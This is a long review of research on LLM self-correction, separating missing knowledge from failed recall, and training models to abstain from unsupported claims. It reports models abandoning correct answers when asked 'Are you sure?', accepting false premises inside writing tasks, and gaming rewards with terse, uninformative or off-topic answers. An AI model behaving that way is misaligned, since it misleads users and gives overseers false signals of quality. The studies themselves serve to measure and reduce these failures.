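In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues found that other studies had also relied on correct answers that a real system would not have. They found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself on general tasks using only feedback from a prompted model. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, or after large-scale fine-tuning. They concluded that the bottleneck was producing good feedback.

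Yes-or-no questions show how much damage poor feedback can do, because a model can correct a wrong answer just by knowing that it is wrong. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked seven models 3,270 such questions, then followed up with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Accuracy fell for every model. GPT-4o changed 11% of its right answers, and Llama 3.1 8B changed 59%. In Llama 3 8B, the question "Are you sure?" had almost the same internal effect as the statement "You are wrong."

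Newer results are more mixed. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 models with downloadable weights. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the same yes-or-no questions, but in only 10 of 28 on grade-school math. On the yes-or-no questions, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. It still ended with 37 fewer right answers, because it had started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones.

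Zhang tried five wordings of the request on 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy on the yes-or-no questions. A neutral wording lowered it the least, while more forceful ones mostly led the models to abandon right answers.

A flag can limit the damage by restricting which answers the model revises. In exploratory tests, Zhang trained classifiers to choose which answers to revise, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. Qwen2.5 7B got 80.8% of the yes-or-no questions right at first, 72.3% after revising every answer and 86.0% with selective revision. But the approach can block useful changes. On a causal reasoning task, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder 30B's accuracy from 56% to 84%, while selective revision left it at 56%.

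### Why reasoning errors are easier to fix

A model can rework a reasoning problem from the question alone, which it can't do with a fact such as a birthday. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on finding true-or-false values that satisfy every condition in a logical formula. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed an average of 66% of the errors, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

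The same study also used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy rose by 1 to 7 percentage points. However, four of the five models changed between half and three-quarters of their right answers to wrong ones. Their scores rose only because they had answered so few questions correctly before revising, between 9.5% and 16.5%. Changing answers at random can also raise a very low multiple-choice score.

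Even in arithmetic, finding an error doesn't guarantee that the model can fix it. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained a probe on simple sums and used it to check addition steps in word problems solved by Gemma 2 2B. Out of 685 steps, the probe flagged 178 wrong ones and 22 right ones. The researchers then told the model that each flagged step looked suspicious and had it redo just that step. With the best wording, the model corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and left all 22 right answers unchanged. When told that the step was definitely wrong, it fixed only 16 errors and made one right answer wrong.

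This was a small model doing sums it could in principle have recomputed. The probe could also often read the first digit of the correct sum from the activations, even when the model wrote the wrong one, which suggests that some failures were not due to missing information.

Li's study of harder grade-school problems also tested whether telling a model where its mistake is helps the model fix it. Each model had to locate its own error and then use that location as a hint. With the hint, GPT-3.5's repairs fell from 45 to 26 out of 168, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 43 to 19 out of 148. A wrong location could have led them away from the real mistake. Li writes that hints hurt all three models, but in the study's own figures DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8 out of 30.

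Repeated attempts appeared to work far better. Within three rounds, GPT-3.5 corrected 114 of its errors and Haiku 90. But Li started only with solutions known to be wrong, so the experiment couldn't measure how many correct solutions the extra rounds would have made wrong.

*Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026) tested revision on right answers as well as wrong ones and found little net benefit. The model started with 76 wrong answers and 124 right ones. When given a general request to review them, it corrected two wrong answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one. When given feedback on the arithmetic, it corrected five and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

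### Handing the model its own errors

A model can't recompute a fact it doesn't know. If it doesn't know Kalai's birthday, even a perfectly accurate error flag only leads to another guess. In such cases, the better feedback that Kamoi and colleagues found lacking would not be enough unless it supplied the fact itself.

A multiple-choice test can hide a model's lack of knowledge, because a model told that its answer is wrong can guess among the remaining options. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) told five models when their answers to four-option questions were wrong, without revealing the right option. Compared with ordinary self-reflection, these perfect flags raised overall accuracy by between 1.1 percentage points (DeepSeek-R1) and 7.4 (GPT-4o). The share of wrong answers that the models fixed varied considerably, but even a model that fixed a third of them might only have been guessing,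 since a random pick from the other three options is right a third of the time.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (October 2026), Jang, Joshi and Yu showed four models the errors in medical explanations the models had written. A separate model split each explanation into claims and flagged the unsupported ones. The original model was then shown the flagged claims and rewrote its explanation.

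GPT-5.4-mini improved the most. The share of its claims that the reference material contradicted fell from 4.2% to 2.0%, and the share that nothing could confirm or refute fell by a third. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash also improved. Qwen3-32B reduced only the contradicted claims, by 19%, and Llama 3.2 3B did not measurably improve.

These rewrites don't show that a model can supply missing facts. For the medical exam questions, the prompt included the reference used to check each flagged claim. In the other tasks, the patient's records were already in the input. Because the researchers measured how many bad claims remained, a model could also improve its score by deleting a claim instead of correcting it.

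Jang and colleagues also had several copies of the same model discuss each case, which is another way to revise without new information. They compared these groups with a single copy in 36 combinations of model, task and group design. In 12 of these, the difference in hallucination was too large to attribute to chance. Hallucination fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in the other eight. Increasing the group from three copies to seven had little effect.

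### Counting what revision fixes and spoils

Whether revision helps overall depends on four numbers: how many wrong claims get flagged, how many right claims get flagged, and what share of each the revision changes for better or worse. The net change in right claims is

(flagged wrong claims × fix rate) − (flagged right claims × spoil rate).

Suppose a text contains 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong. A detector flags 80 of the wrong claims and 90 of the 900 right ones. The model revises all 170, fixing 5% of the flagged wrong claims and making 30% of the flagged right claims wrong. It fixes 4 claims and introduces 27 new errors, so the number of wrong claims rises from 100 to 123.

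These inputs are illustrative but fairly close to what the studies found. The detector is slightly better than Obeso and colleagues' strongest probe on long answers, which caught 72% of errors at the same rate of false flags. The 30% spoil rate is within the range that Zhang, Qiu and colleagues found when they asked models if they were sure of their answers to yes-or-no questions.

To break even, the model must fix 27 of the 80 flagged errors, or about 34%. Only the fix rate varies in the table.

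| Fix rate for flagged errors | Fixed | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3%, a blind guess at a birthday | 0.2 | 27 | −27 |
| 5% | 4 | 27 | −23 |
| 11.8%, the best result in the arithmetic study | 9 | 27 | −18 |
| 34% | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 60% | 48 | 27 | +21 |

The more accurate the original text is, the harder it is to revise it without lowering its accuracy. Reitich shows that if 75% of the answers are right at first, revision must fix a share of the wrong ones at least three times as large as the share of right ones it spoils. At 90% the ratio is nine, and at 95% it is 19. Revision that helps a weak model can therefore harm a strong one, even if it fixes the same share of wrong answers and spoils the same share of right ones in both.

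More rounds of revision wouldn't solve this. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models how accuracy changes over repeated rounds. If the rates of fixing and spoiling claims stay constant, accuracy settles where each round fixes as many claims as it spoils. In the example, each round fixes 4% of wrong claims and spoils 3% of right ones, so accuracy would eventually drop from 90% to about 57%. Real rates would probably change from round to round, so 57% is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

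A better detector would reduce the damage. If it falsely flagged only 9 correct claims instead of 90, revision would spoil about three, and the break-even fix rate would fall from 34% to about 3.4%. A perfect detector would flag all 100 errors and no correct claims, so revision could do no harm. But revision would still leave 95 errors uncorrected at a fix rate of 5%.

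## Telling missing knowledge from knowledge the model fails to use

When a model can't correct a wrong claim, the fix depends on whether the right fact is missing from its weights or is stored there but the model fails to recall it. A missing fact has to come from a document or a change to the weights. For a recall failure, a different prompt or more thinking may be enough, and further training can make the model better at recalling facts it has stored.

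The right fix depends on whether the model lacks a fact or fails to use it. If it lacks the fact, more thinking wastes computation and may only produce a more elaborate wrong answer. If it already has the fact, teaching it again risks side effects for little gain, and training the model to say "I don't know" loses an answer it could have given. Retrieval can help in either case, but only if a document containing the fact is available.

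### Five tests for a missing fact

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, developed tests that need only a model's answers, so they also work on commercial models whose weights are secret. One of the facts they test, taken from Wikipedia, is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. If a model names the wrong bassist, five tests can help show why.

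1. **Repeat the question in several phrasings.** Ask each version several times, without letting the model think first. If the right name usually comes up, the first error was a slip. If it comes up now and then, the model may hold the fact weakly or may be guessing. If it never comes up, the cause is still open.
2. **Reverse the question.** Ask which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. If the model answers "Love and Money," its weights probably link the two names, and the original error was a recall failure. But the mention of Friends Again might be enough of a clue on its own. If the model fails in both directions, the fact may still be there.
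3. **Restore the context in which the model probably learned the fact.** Give it the opening of the Wikipedia article, up to the words "along with bassist," and let it continue. If it writes "Bobby Paterson," the weights hold the fact. Failure suggests that the fact is missing, although the model might have learned it from a different text.
4. **Allow thinking.** Let the model write out intermediate text before it answers the original question. If it now gets the name right consistently, thinking is the remedy. If it passed the context test but still fails here, it needs a better prompt or training in recall. If it failed the context test but succeeds here, it may have worked out the answer from other facts.
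5. **Offer multiple choice.** List Paterson with three plausible alternatives, and shuffle the order each time. A model that fails this test and all the others very probably lacks the fact.

Passing only the multiple-choice test is weak evidence of a recall failure, because picking one of four equally likely options takes just 2 bits of information.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test that reveals less of the answer than multiple choice does. The tester supplies only the first token of the answer, such as "Bobby," and the model must produce the rest. As a control, the tester tries wrong first tokens that fit the same type of answer and to which the model assigns about the same probability as the correct one.

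### What it means to encode a fact and to know it

Calderon and colleagues turned most of these tests into exact definitions. They asked a model each question eight times, and another model graded the answers. The score for a question *q* is

*g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*),

where *c* is the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones. Evasive or partly right answers don't count.

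A model **encodes** a fact if it scores above 0.5 on at least one of two context tests. In one, it continues the original passage, and in the other, it answers a question placed after the passage. Both tests run with thinking off so that the model can't reason its way to the answer.

A model **knows** a fact if it scores above 0.5 on all four ordinary questions, which ask about the fact in both directions with two phrasings each. This was tested with and without thinking. Together, the two definitions give five profiles, shown here with the share of facts in each for four of the models.

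| Profile | Passes a context test | Answers all four questions | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 56.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 23.1% |
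| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The profile named "recall failure" covers only facts that the model cannot recall even with thinking. In the ordinary sense of the term, a model has also had a recall failure when it gets a fact wrong without thinking but right with thinking.

The facts come from WikiProfile, which has ten questions on each of 2,150 facts: two context tests, four ordinary questions and a multiple-choice version of each ordinary question. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, used Google Search to find and discard those with more than one right answer, and graded the responses. GPT-5 regraded 4,160 of the responses and gave the same grade to 98.2% of them.

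### Most of the facts were there

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and collected about 4.5 million answers. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, yet without thinking they failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts. Even with thinking, 11% to 12% were encoded but not recalled. GPT-5.2 encoded somewhat fewer facts than GPT-5, but recall failures still accounted for over 70% of the facts it did not know.

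Smaller models more often lacked the fact altogether. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts the model did not encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Over the same range, recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The larger models encoded far more facts but could not reliably recall many of the added ones.

The definitions account for part of the gap between encoding and knowing. A model needs to pass only one of two context tests to count as encoding a fact, but it must pass all four ordinary questions to count as knowing it. If it had an independent 92% chance of passing each question, it would pass all four only 72% of the time.

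Without thinking, GPT-5 met the full definition of knowing for about 65% of the facts it encoded. When the question ran in the same direction as the Wikipedia text, it answered both phrasings correctly for 83% of the encoded facts. For someone who only asks questions in that direction, the shortfall is about 17% rather than 35%.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures were more common for obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with those from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the obscure ones. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 85% of the popular ones without thinking, but 63% of the obscure ones.

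Reversing the question also made recall harder for 12 of the 13 models. GPT-5's score fell from 83% to 74%. Earlier researchers called this the *reversal curse*, where a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. They usually took it to mean that the model had never learned the link in that direction.

Calderon and colleagues argue that the difficulty with reversed questions is a recall problem, because it disappeared in multiple choice. Nine models did better on the reversed multiple-choice questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. This shows that the models have some information about the reversed link, but perhaps not enough to produce the answer. Some of the wrong options may also have been easy to rule out. For the question about the band that Paterson formed with former members of Friends Again, one of the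 three wrong options was Friends Again.

Rewording the questions made no measurable difference. None of the 104 comparisons between questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording and more conversational versions showed a significant effect on scores. A new phrasing might still help the model recall an individual fact, because these comparisons used overall scores. But a model that fails with two or three phrasings probably won't succeed with a tenth, and the context test is likely to be more informative.

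### What thinking can recover

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they did not encode. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 percentage points on obscure facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions shrank from nine points to two.

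This is surprising because the questions don't require any reasoning. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations:

- **More varied answers.** Thinking adds randomness, so the model might hit on the right answer more often by luck. But luck wouldn't make the right answer more consistent, and in models trained to think, it did become more consistent.
- **Inference.** The model might derive the answer from other facts. If it knows that Oasis formed in Manchester and that a Manchester club called the Boardwalk hosted new bands, it might guess that Oasis first played there. The study can't exclude this, but derivation should also work for facts the model doesn't encode, and there thinking rarely helped.
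- **Easier recall.** Writing down related facts may recreate some of the context in which the model learned the answer. The researchers consider this the most likely explanation.

Asking an ordinary model to think step by step was less effective. With this prompt, most of the Gemma 3 models answered more questions correctly at least once, but fewer questions correctly on a consistent basis. The extra text may have made their answers more varied without improving recall.

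In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning let models recall facts they otherwise could not, but that inventing a fact while reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely. Choosing reasoning attempts whose stated facts were all true improved accuracy. A tester who reads the reasoning may therefore learn more than one who sees only the answer.

A model that still fails after thinking may have the knowledge but search its memory poorly. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia questions, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. It concluded that, by default, such models don't reason as well as they could when recalling facts, but that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning.

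### Facts outside Wikipedia

These results probably overstate how much knowledge a model has stored about the world in general. AI developers tend to include Wikipedia in their training data, and even its least-viewed pages cover subjects that someone thought worth an article. The researchers also discarded more than half of their 5,000 candidate facts, mostly because a question was ambiguous, too easy or had several possible answers.

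If a fact was never in the training text, as with a company's internal records or events after training ended, it is missing no matter how large the model is, and there is no original context to restore. A tester can usually skip the five tests for such facts and look for a document that states them.

Very rare public facts are harder to classify. When Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 on stock values, basketball scores and lottery numbers, more reasoning barely helped, which would be consistent with missing knowledge. But they compared low reasoning with medium rather than with none, and did not try to restore the context in which the model might have seen the numbers.

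The newest models Calderon and colleagues tested were Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. Newer ones have since been released and may recall more of what they encode. Profiling a frontier model on all of WikiProfile costs about $500, and using fewer questions or samples costs less. Hospitals and law firms, for example, could run the same procedure on other collections of text to find out whether a model encodes the facts they care about.

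### Sorting facts by repeated sampling

A simpler method is to ask the model the same question many times and see how often the right answer appears. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used their version, SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), to sort facts before fine-tuning a model on them.

For each question, they wrote ten prompts, each containing four solved examples of the same kind. From each prompt, they collected one *greedy* answer, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, and 16 answers generated with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four categories.

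| Category | Greedy answers | Random samples | Example question and right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Right at least once | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
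| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

For PaLM 2-S, an older Google model, 24% of the facts in a collection of questions about people, places and organizations were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown.

Gekhman and colleagues checked their Unknown labels by testing the model on separate questions after fine-tuning. It answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown questions correctly, whichever category of facts it had been fine-tuned on. They also tried labeling facts by showing the model the right answer and asking whether it was true. These labels were less reliable, because when a similar share of facts was labeled unknown this way, the model later answered more of those questions correctly.

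WeaklyKnown facts are natural candidates for recall failure, but the model may have guessed some of them by luck. A model that guessed birthdays at random would have about a 36% chance of naming the right one at least once in 160 samples. A single correct answer is even weaker evidence of knowledge when there are fewer possible answers. A tester can account for lucky guesses by comparing how often the model gives the right answer with how often it gives particular wrong ones.

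The label Unknown also doesn't prove that a fact is missing. SLiCK never restores the original context, so it could label a fact Unknown even if the model would complete the Wikipedia sentence correctly. *On the Tip of the Tongue* cites earlier research in which models ranked the right answer above wrong ones but failed to generate it even after extensive sampling. SLiCK is useful for sorting thousands of facts with little compute, and the context test can then show which of the Unknown facts the model lacks.

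### False claims that a model accepts inside a task

Sometimes a model fails to correct an error because of the surrounding request. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested eight models on 300 requests that contained a false claim. One asked the model to describe the features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008." Given only this request, DeepSeek-V3.2 pointed out that the car reached customers in 2012. When the researchers added details of a writing task, the same model accepted the false date and wrote the description.

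The details described the user's role, the output format and what to leave out. GPT-5.1 objected to 289 of the 300 false claims when given the requests alone, but it went along with 259 of those 289 (90%) in at least one task. Qwen3.5-Plus had the lowest rate, at 19%.

These rates are high partly because the researchers tried up to ten versions of each task and counted a claim as accepted if the model fully accepted it in any version. In a separate test with a single combined version, models fully accepted between 4% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 60% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of the claims. Many tasks also told the model to omit disclaimers or extra explanations, so some models were following instructions. Describing the user's role and purpose raised full acceptance by 0.4 percentage points on average, while a mild request to leave out extra commentary raised it by 10.

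Chen and colleagues argue that the models still register the error internally. In Qwen3.5-9B, they found that the false words were about as surprising to the model inside a task as alone. This is weak evidence, because the words might be equally surprising in both settings even if the model never recognized them as false. It is more convincing that the model objects when it sees the request alone.

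An objection doesn't always mean the model can supply the right fact. The researchers also counted a response as a correction if the model refused the request or said it couldn't verify the claim.

When told to check facts, Qwen3.5-9B objected to 20.5% of 134 claims that it had previously accepted inside a task, but the instruction did not help Llama 3.1 8B. Changing Qwen's internal activity to favor correction raised that share to 58%, but lowered the model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 78% to 61%. A simpler way to diagnose the problem is to ask the model about the claim separately from the task.

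### Errors that a model corrects only in other people's text

Models can also miss an error in their own answer that they would correct in a user's message. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured this by putting the same mistake in both places. In one condition, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and suggests 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, Tsui writes "The answer is 3" as the start of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. The *blind spot* is

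1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message).

A blind spot of 100% means the model never recovers from errors in its own reply, even though it corrects some of them in the user's message. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. On grade-school math, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 65% of the time when the error was in the user's message, but only 2% when it was in the model's own reply.

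Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%. The word contains no information about the answer, so the models must already have been able to find many of the corrections. Tsui traces the problem to fine-tuning data, which consists mostly of polished answers and rarely shows someone noticing and fixing a mistake. Reasoning models, which train on many such examples, had a small blind spot or did better on errors in their own replies.

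But these were mostly math and logic errors, which a model can fix by working through the problem again. Tsui also tested two small models on factual errors from their own earlier answers, presenting each error as if the user had made it. Qwen2.5 7B corrected about 5% of its 76 errors, and Llama 3.1 8B corrected 11% of its 130. The models must have known enough to fix those errors, but the rest could reflect either missing facts or failures to recall them, because Tsui did not restore the context in which the models might have learned the answers.

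## Training a model to withhold claims it cannot support

A developer who can flag a model's errors can also use the flags as scores in reinforcement learning. This training can teach the model to stop guessing when it doesn't know a fact, such as Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday. It can't teach the model the birthday itself unless the model happens to guess it.

### What a verdict can teach

A common form of RL, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), compares a model's answers to the same question with each other. The model writes a group of answers, and each answer *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ. The *advantage* of the answer is

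*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*),

where the mean and the standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight dates for Kalai's birthday, and a perfect checker gives 1 to a right date and 0 to a wrong one. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If one date is right, its advantage is about 2.65 and that of each wrong date is about −0.38, so the right date becomes more likely. But a group rarely includes the right date. If each date has a 0.1% chance of being right, only about 0.8% of groups of eight include it (1 − 0.999⁸).

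An imperfect checker makes the problem worse. Suppose a checker accepted 80% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones, as GPT 5.4 did with basketball scores. If only 100 of 100,000 samples were right, it would accept 80 right answers and almost 12,000 wrong ones, so more than 99% of the rewards would go to wrong answers.

Suppose that seven of the eight answers are wrong dates and the eighth is "I don't know." If the abstention earns a reward of 1, its advantage is 2.65, the same as for the right date. The model can produce this answer without knowing anything about Kalai, so training can reinforce it.

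The reward for abstaining has to be higher than the reward for a false answer, though. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward schemes. A two-level scheme gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know." A three-level scheme gave 0 for an abstention. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions that it answered without documents.

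| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The two-level reward raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from facts the model already recalled some of the time. But the model stopped abstaining, and its wrong answers rose by ten points. The three-level reward removed more than half of the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by about one point.

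Wei and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, and where all 256 were wrong, they trained the model to reply "I don't know." Llama then got 19.9% of the test questions right and 33.5% wrong, both worse than with the three-level reward.

### Rewarding answers that no document contradicts

Most real requests come without an answer key. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used web pages instead. Their *binary retrieval-augmented reward* is 1 if a second model finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1. The training worked as follows:

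1. The researchers took real requests from a large collection of chatbot conversations, and had GPT-4.1 pick out those that call for checkable facts.
2. They ran a Google search on the reference answer to each request and saved up to ten web pages. They dropped requests with fewer than three.
3. The model in training, Qwen3 8B or Qwen3 4B, wrote a group of answers to each request. For each answer, a keyword search picked the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages.
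4. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared the whole answer with the passages and looked for contradictions.
5. GRPO then adjusted the weights. A *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from their original values, kept the model close to its starting point.

For Qwen3 8B, the share of wrong claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, averaged over two test sets. The share of short questions it answered wrongly fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. For Qwen3 4B, these error rates fell from 66.2% to 37.7% on long answers and from 68.7% to 41.9% on short questions.

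On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained 8B model abstained on 55% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 71% of the questions to 27%, while its right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. The training hardly changed how many facts the model could produce. When the researchers told it to guess rather than abstain, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training.

In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. An all-or-nothing reward favors this kind of cutting because every extra claim is another chance to lose the whole reward. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being correct, an answer with 30 claims has about a 4% chance of containing no errors, and an answer with 14 claims has about a 23% chance.

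Training a model to withhold unsupported claims can lead it to write almost nothing. When the KL penalty was too weak, the model learned to get reward by giving short, uninformative answers. A stronger penalty prevented this.

The researchers also ran ten tests of other abilities, including instruction following, reasoning and coding. The 8B model's average score rose from 61.6 to 62.2. Its largest loss was two points, on a test of following precise instructions. The researchers stopped training if any of these scores dropped by more than 10%, which is partly why the side effects were small.

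The checker used for the reward looks only for contradictions, so a false claim earns full reward if the saved pages don't mention the subject. This is most likely for obscure facts, which models also get wrong most often. The final evaluation of long answers was stricter and counted a claim as right only if the evidence supported it.

### Partial credit for partly right answers

An all-or-nothing reward treats an answer with one error like an answer with twenty. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, gave partial credit instead. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, then used a tool called VeriScore to split each answer into claims and check them against Google results. The reward was

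*R* = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*B*,

where *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the total number of claims. *B* is 1 if another model judges the answer better than the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The first part approximates *factual precision*, the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports. The second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The weights λ and μ set how much these count.

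The researchers added the relevance term because models scored well on the other terms with mostly irrelevant answers. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that Wildes is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed, but most of it was not about Wildes.

The table compares different versions of the reward, with results averaged over six test sets. The last column shows how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer to be better than the original model's.

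| What the reward counts | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

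The version with the highest precision wrote the answers the judge rated lowest. The researchers trained their main model for precision and relevance. That model made more supported claims than the original, so it did more than withhold doubtful ones. Reasoning before answering may have helped it recall facts, as thinking did in Calderon and colleagues' experiments, or the model may have added facts that were easier to get right.

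Chen, Asai and colleagues compared their all-or-nothing reward with a VeriScore reward on Qwen3 8B. The two did about equally well on long answers, where 37.5% of claims were wrong with the all-or-nothing reward and 40.6% with VeriScore. But VeriScore lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, from 54.7 to 42.2, while the all-or-nothing reward left it at 53.9. This comparison doesn't fairly test the full partial-credit method, because the researchers describe no relevance term in their VeriScore reward, and Llama's answers also got worse without that term.

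Both studies relied on language models to judge the facts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people check their results, and they used versions of VeriScore for both training and evaluation. A model trained this way might learn some of VeriScore's mistakes.

### Removing unknown claims from training examples

Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to guess. If the example answers contain facts that the model doesn't hold, it learns to state such facts anyway, and training on unknown facts can increase hallucination. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested *knowledge-aligned* fine-tuning, which limits the examples to what the base model already knows. Their main method, Recall Rewrite, has five steps:

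1. A teacher model, GPT-5 mini, splits each example answer into claims. Claims that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions, stay in.
2. For each other claim, the teacher writes five questions that would bring out the fact, and the base model answers each question twice.
3. The teacher judges whether each reply supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
4. The claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get a supporting reply and no more than two get a contradicting one.
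5. The teacher rewrites the example without the unknown claims. If too little remains to answer the request, it writes a refusal.

A claim can count as known if only two of ten replies support it, which is a fairly low bar. When the researchers applied the method to 3,468 examples for Qwen3 4B, about 79% of the tested claims passed. They then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten examples and asked it for biographies of 500 people.

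They compared Recall Rewrite with the original examples and three other ways of choosing claims. One used the base model's own answers as the examples, and another also checked those answers against Wikipedia. The third removed claims to which the base model assigned a low probability.

| Training examples | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
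| Base model's own answers | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Base model's own answers, fact-checked | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Low-probability claims removed | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite raised the share of claims that were supported by 20 percentage points but halved the number of supported claims. The figures imply that unsupported claims fell much further, from about 9,000 to 2,000. Most of the lost supported claims were in biographies that the model no longer wrote. In the biographies it still wrote, it made about ten supported claims on average, the same as with the original examples. However, the people it still wrote about were probably better known.

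Becker and colleagues found that nearly all the refusals were on subjects the model had hallucinated about after ordinary fine-tuning. They also report an average factuality score of 76.4% for Recall Rewrite, but this counts every refusal as a fully supported answer. Without the refusals, the average would be about 52%.

Removing low-probability claims may be the better choice when coverage matters, because it raised the share of supported claims by nine percentage points and lost almost none of them. A high number of refusals also doesn't have to mean so little information. The official chat version of Qwen3 4B refused 243 of the biographies and still made 6,100 supported claims, although its developer used far more training data and additional stages of post-training.

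To check that the known claims caused the improvement, the researchers varied the share of known claims while keeping the number of examples fixed. When the examples contained only known claims, 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported, and the model refused 214 times. When half of the claims were unknown, support fell to 39.5% and refusals to 13. With only unknown claims, the figures were 39.1% and 4. All three training sets contained 302 refusals, so refusals in the training data were not enough to teach the model when to refuse. The unknown claims in the examples probably taught it to answer even when it lacked the knowledge.

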